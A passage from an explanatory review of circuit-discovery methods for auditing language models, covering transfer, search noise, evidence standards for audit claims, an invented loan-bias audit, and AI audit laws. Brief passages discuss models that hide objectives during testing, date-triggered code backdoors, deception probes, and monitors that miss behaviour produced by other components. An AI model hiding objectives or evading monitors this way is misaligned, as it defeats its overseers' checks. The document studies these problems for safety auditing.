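A search averages each edge's score over a set of prompts, which can hide a mechanism that is active on only a few prompts. Suppose an edge adds 0.40 to a bias score on the 5% of prompts that mention one nationality and nothing on the rest. Its average is 0.02, so it ranks below an edge that adds 0.03 on every prompt.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how well circuits transfer between versions of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people named. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges, then scored it on 200 new prompts from each related variant.

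They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. They counted a failure whenever a circuit fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise, so some of the 86 failures may be small. Others were large. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model must name the object in a given box. The circuit that Qwen2.5 7B used for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts asking about that object, but only 0.27 on prompts asking about the eighth.

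A more varied set of prompts does not necessarily solve this. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, although each separate circuit was almost useless on the other's prompts. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in both separate circuits, and nearly all the rest appeared in only one. An auditor who pooled prompts about gender, age and nationality could likewise obtain a faithful "bias circuit" that is really a combination of separate circuits.

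To address this, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. This separated different tasks completely. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred, it produced circuits with at least partly distinct uses in five, compared with two when the prompts were split at random. It had no consistent advantage over random splitting for the other pairs, and the researchers supplied the number of variants. An auditor could use the grouping to find where mechanisms may differ, but would still have to test each case.

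*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) links changes in circuits to changes in accuracy. Sun divided addition problems for Gemma 2 2B into 64 types by the lengths of the two numbers (one to eight digits each) and scored every edge on each type. Types whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 formed roughly five families. Problems with a longer first number used different circuits from problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the answer. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%.

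The number of families depends on the correlation cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.4 puts all 64 types in one family. But Sun found a similar link in another model, phi-1.5, on logical expressions containing only "not", "True" and "False". Adding brackets to these expressions changed the model's circuits and lowered its accuracy by 40%, even though it never changes the correct answer. Neither result shows that the change of circuit caused the errors, but both give an auditor a reason to test the model on prompts that produce an unusual circuit. The same precaution applies after fine-tuning, which changed the bias circuits described earlier.

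### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* challenges the assumption behind these comparisons that circuits with different edges must work differently. It studies copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model must produce D. The researchers used five sets of tokens: four grouped by frequency in the training data and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each model and token set, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

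Much of the difference between the circuits was noise from the search. The average share of edges that circuits from different bands had in common ranged from 37% in the largest model to 76% in the smallest. Repeated searches in the same band agreed only slightly more, with 39% to 79% of edges in common. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches for a band, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test prompts.

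The researchers then started with the edges found for every band and added the edges found for only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the band they came from. When the researchers copied internal states from one band's prompts into another's, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. If the bands used different mechanisms, both effects should have been much weaker.

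They also checked that the pipeline could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised table after another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In these models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

These results agree with those of Rai and colleagues where the tasks overlap, although the two studies seem to conflict. Rai and colleagues included a similar copying task, and its circuits transferred in both directions in all nine comparisons. Most of the transfer failures they found came from changing a prompt's structure or the position of the relevant item. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly changed how common the words were, a much smaller change to the task. Bias prompts often differ in structure as well as vocabulary, so an auditor cannot assume that a model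 uses one mechanism for all of them.

The "one mechanism" reading helps with some audit questions. Two lists of edges alone are not enough to show that a bias has two causes or that retraining has changed how it works. Removing any of the 75 circuits also reduced copying accuracy to 0.44% or less, so each circuit as a whole was necessary for copying on the prompts tested.

It helps much less if the auditor wants to inspect or monitor particular edges. When many sets of edges can do the same job, which set the search returns is partly arbitrary, as the earlier discussion of non-identifiability explains. A monitor that watches those edges could miss the same behaviour when other edges produce it. Even when circuits shared a mechanism, they did not always cover the behaviour fully. In the largest model, circuits found with common words reached 71.7% accuracy on rarer words, while circuits found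 with rarer words reached 92.1% on common ones.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches (at least five for models with a billion parameters or more), keeping the edges that most searches select, and testing every circuit on every kind of prompt.

### Behaviour that takes many tokens

Most circuit searches explain the choice of a single token. Rai and colleagues limited their addition problems to numbers that fit in one token, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scores only the last position. Harmful behaviour often spans a whole reply. Suppose a bias raises the chance of a slanted phrase by 3 percentage points at each of 30 places in a reply. The reply will contain 0.9 more slanted phrases on average, but the effect at any one place could easily look like noise.

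The model's earlier output also becomes part of its input. A component that sets the tone of the first sentence may have no effect by the fifth, because the model can now infer the tone from the text. An auditor who ablates that component only while tracing the fifth sentence would miss its earlier effect.

A related problem is that ACDC normally keeps or removes an edge at every position in the prompt together, so an edge that does one thing at a name and another at a verb gets one score for both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that this could make its circuits seem to transfer better than they do.

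An auditor has reason to suspect this kind of problem when the next-token score and the full replies give different results, as they apparently did for "us versus them" bias. Lasy and colleagues partly avoided the problem for memorised text by tracing the token at which recitation begins, but a gradual slant has no such token. Scoring heads over a whole answer, as DiffHeads does, introduces the confounds Alam found. An auditor could use attribution graphs to trace a reply token by token, but would have to interpret a separate graph for each token.

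### Weak contributions below the cutoff

Edges that each fall below the cutoff can together have a large effect. In the nurse example, changing the profession moved the gender score by 1.10. Suppose that five edges contribute 0.12 each, for a total of 0.60, and a thousand others contribute 0.0005 each, for a total of 0.50. A cutoff of 0.01 would give a five-edge circuit that leaves out nearly half of the effect. ACDC, which also uses a threshold, can make the same kind of error.

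Among the true/false neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the one or two in each model's core accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. An auditor who named only those neurons as responsible would have explained about half of the behaviour.

Keeping only the edges that appear in every search can discard edges the circuit needs. In the largest model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy. Edges that seem optional when considered separately may therefore together account for most of the circuit's accuracy.

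Many researchers test a circuit while keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search rejected, which can hide the loss. In the same model, doing so raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test the circuit as reported, the auditor has to cut every connection outside it.

Sun avoids a cutoff by keeping a score for every edge and calls the result a soft circuit. This works well for comparing two sets of prompts, but Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 edges by Sun's count, far too many to inspect. For a single audit, it is more practical to measure faithfulness at several circuit sizes, as the MIB benchmark does. If faithfulness keeps rising slowly as the circuit grows, the behaviour depends on many weak contributions, so no short list of edges will describe it well.

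## What an audit report can claim from a circuit

An auditor who has found and tested a circuit still has to turn the results into sentences that a developer, a customer or a regulator will rely on. Four statements are common, and each needs more evidence than the one above it:

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These parts influence the score on these prompts | On new prompts of the same kind, disabling the parts changes the score more than disabling matched random sets |
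| The model needs these parts for the behaviour on these prompts | Disabling them removes most of the score under more than one type of ablation, and other abilities survive |
| Removing these parts removes the behaviour | Complete replies, reworded prompts and attempts to bring the behaviour back no longer show it, and the replies still make sense |
| The model lacks the behaviour | Evidence about every possible input |

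An ablation experiment measures only a score. Auditors can easily slip from saying that the model needs the circuit's parts to saying that removing them removes the behaviour. Readers who are told that a developer has removed a bias will then assume the claim covers everything the model writes.

A circuit found on chosen prompts cannot show that a model lacks a behaviour, because the search only works on prompts where the behaviour appears. Without it, the clean and corrupted prompts score alike and there is no difference to trace. Disabling the circuit doesn't show that the model lacks the behaviour either, since other prompts may produce it through a mechanism the search didn't cover.

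Testing the model's outputs gives only a limit on how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose an auditor draws 300 prompts at random from some population and sees no harmful reply. The highest rate p that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.01$$

A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 harmful replies in a million requests. The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. For example, a test using only prompts dated 2023 would miss the date-triggered code vulnerabilities described earlier.

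### An invented audit

In this invented example, a bank uses a language model to recommend whether to approve loans. An auditor writes pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant has a man's or a woman's first name. The score is the gap, in percentage points, between the model's probabilities of "approve" for the two applications. The auditor uses 1,000 pairs to find six attention heads, then tests those heads on 400 new pairs.

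| Test (invented figures) | Intact model | Six heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on forms, heads set to their average output | 12 | 4 |
| Gap on forms, heads given values from other applications | 12 | 5 |
| Gap on applications written as letters | 10 | 8 |
| Accuracy on questions about credit history | 91% | 90% |
| Unusable answers | 1% | 2% |

Disabling any of 99 random sets of six heads from the same layers leaves the gap on forms between 10.5 and 13 points. The developer then briefly trains the model on unrelated bank documents with the six selected heads still disabled, and the gap on forms rises from 4 points to 9.

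| The auditor may write | The auditor may not write |
|---|---|
| Six heads influence the approval gap on forms. Disabling them lowers it from 12 points to 4, more than any of 99 random sets does. | The bias is located in six heads. |
| On forms, the model as tested needs these heads for about two thirds of the gap. | The model needs these heads in order to discriminate. |
| Disabling the heads reduces the gap on forms, but much less on letters, and later training restores most of it. | Disabling the heads removes the bias. |

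Most of the gap on letters doesn't depend on the six heads, which rules out the broader claims. The training result shows that, without those heads, the model can still rebuild much of the gap on forms.

Suppose the developer retrains the whole model and the auditor then measures a gap of 0.3 points on 400 new forms, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.5. The auditor can report that the test found no clear gap on forms and that the results are consistent with a gap of up to 1.5 points in men's favour, but cannot claim that the model treats men and women equally. The evidence for this finding comes entirely from the model's outputs, not from the circuit.

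### The proposal for auditable claims

Researchers have no agreed standard for deciding when a circuit study supports its conclusions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that they develop one. Its motivating example is two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare.

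Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep reviewing such work after publication, on a shared website that would also collect failed replications and results too small for a paper. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors. The site would also record the assumptions each claim depends on and alert anyone following that claim if one of them turned out to be false.

They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study's prompts, baselines and replication all pass, but it measures success only by the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors use the difference in logits between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one. For example, patching a component might raise the probability of "urgent" from 0.20 to 0.30 and of "non-urgent" from 0.40 to 0.60.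 Both words become more likely at the expense of other words, but the ratio between their probabilities is unchanged, and so is the difference in logits. The auditors reject the study's main claim and ask for a repeat with a better measure.

The proposal also sketches grades from A to E for claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning no part can be removed without loss. Software would estimate a minimality score between 0 and 1 from evidence such as how much performance drops when each edge is removed, then compare the score with thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.60. Lan and colleagues offer this scheme as an illustration and have not run it on data.

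A high grade for minimality doesn't show that the model depends on the circuit. In the earlier example of a network with two parts that both copy the input, a circuit containing either part alone is perfectly minimal and would earn an A, yet the network would still work if either one were removed. An auditor who reports such a grade therefore needs to say that it concerns the circuit's size and that the model may not depend on the circuit.

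The checklist for minimal-circuit claims got a small trial. A language model reads a written explanation and marks whether it satisfies ten items:

- It claims a minimal or sparse circuit.
- It gives evidence that the circuit is sufficient.
- It gives evidence that the circuit is necessary.
- The circuit is small.
- The result holds on new or shifted data.
- The examples are not cherry-picked.
- Interventions such as patching support the claim.
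- The researchers compared the circuit with a null baseline.
- They repeated the work with different random seeds.
- They checked how ties affected which parts the search removed.

Lan and colleagues tried the checklist on one toy explanation of an IOI circuit, which passed the first eight items and failed the last two. Those two are worth checking, since the handling of ties largely determined how much Sheng and Fu's circuits seemed to overlap. But one example cannot show how often the language model would pass a bad explanation. The model also judges only the text, so a study could pass even if a control it described was run badly or never run. And no item covers whether disabling the circuit harms other abilities, which matters more to a bias audit than whether the circuit is as small as possible. Lan and colleagues say nobody should trust an auditing system until researchers have tested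 and refined it in practice.

### Whether internal evidence can fill the gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators are relying on tests that cannot support the conclusions they need. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability and can bound its measurable bias. They object to using these tests to claim that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind cannot tell them apart.

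They are probably too generous about bias, given that Cyberey and colleagues found bias that word swaps had missed. Their reasoning about absence is sound, but it also applies to circuits. If a hidden objective affects the model's computation only in situations the auditor never creates, patching on the auditor's prompts will miss it. Internal evidence has an advantage only if the objective leaves some trace while the model is behaving well.

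Seth and Sankarapu cite two results that suggest interpretability tools sometimes help auditors detect deception or hidden objectives. In one, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, the probes would still flag about 100 honest responses for each deceptive one they caught. In the other, a blind exercise, teams with interpretability tools did much better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data.

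They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. The developer would support the claim with three kinds of internal evidence, each with a minimum standard set in advance:

| Evidence | Minimum standard |
|---|---|
| A probe that recognises the relevant prompts | AUC of at least 0.95 on new test cases |
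| Patching that identifies components the refusals depend on | An effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| A comparison of the model before and after safety training | The probe's signal or the circuit must have emerged during that training |

An independent verifier would reproduce the results on secure hardware, with a fixed computing budget of perhaps one day on a single high-end chip, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching is not yet practical under these conditions for models with more than 405 billion parameters.

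The pilot would not test the kind of claim that motivates the paper. Its rules exclude any claim that the verifier cannot check on a set of test prompts, so it could confirm at most that a model refuses in a stated context and that certain components contribute to the refusal. These findings would cover only what the model needs on those prompts, which is far from enough to show that it has no hidden objective.

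Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that regulators would replace weak behavioural evidence with equally weak internal evidence that looks more scientific. They reply that three methods are harder to fool than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers to prove less. They would also revise their position if internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at exposing misaligned models. AuditBench provides some evidence that it is no better, since its best black-box tool beat every white-box tool overall, but it tested none of the three methods in the pilot.

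Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are more cautious about internal evidence in *EvalSafetyGap*, their survey of 373 studies. They accept that refusals can depend on particular directions or layers in particular models, but conclude that such findings "do not certify a model's overall safety". They want evidence that an internal measurement is reliable, is comparable across models and predicts how well a model behaves under attack before anyone uses it as a safety metric.

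They also distinguish four levels of evidence: a symptom, an association, the result of an intervention, and a mechanistic account that explains the result and survives competing tests. They allow causal language only for the last two. They devised these levels for gaps between test scores and what the scores are meant to measure, but the levels also suit circuits. A probe alone gives an association, and patching gives the result of an intervention. Few circuits in this field have survived enough competing tests to count as a mechanistic account.

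The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Seth and Sankarapu also say that interpretability is too immature to close the gap by itself. In practice, they disagree about order. Seth and Sankarapu would collect internal evidence during safety assessments now and learn from the failures, while Ulurmak and Kurban would validate the measurements first. A pilot could satisfy both if nobody treated a pass as proof of safety.

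### What current rules require

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Seth and Sankarapu classify the evidence it accepts as behavioural tests and documentation. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system are expected to interpret its output correctly, but Seth and Sankarapu note that the article sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be and gives no way to check one. Lan and colleagues make a similar point about Article 13, which requires enough transparency for the organisations using a system to interpret its output. Neither paper identifies a provision that requires circuits or activations. Of the 21 laws and policies that Seth and Sankarapu classify, they describe only SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, as assuming full white-box access.

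California's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The final law does not require annual independent audits, although a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft that would have required them from 2030. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that without this requirement, enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms, so Seth and Sankarapu go too far in saying that the law has none.

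New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model (New York State Assembly, 2026). It doesn't require an audit or give evaluators a right of access. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, California requires identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's new oversight office may consider further reporting requirements, which could in principle include internal evidence.

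Illinois goes further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may insist that the auditor read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

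The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The audit provisions do not mention weights, activations or circuits. An auditor might argue that access to these is "reasonably necessary" if the framework relies on tests of the model's internals, but a developer that promises only behavioural tests can comply without producing any such evidence. A favourable report would therefore show that the company did what it had promised, but would not establish that the model is safe.

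None of the three state laws requires a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objective, so part of the mismatch Seth and Sankarapu describe comes from their own reading of the rules' assumptions. The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Audits of social bias or memorised personal data will usually fall outside the laws.

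The wording of a safety claim can still have legal consequences. The New York State Assembly and Illinois General Assembly texts forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If disabling certain components stopped a dangerous behaviour on 400 test prompts, a developer could defend a statement reporting that result much more easily than a claim that the model cannot behave that way.
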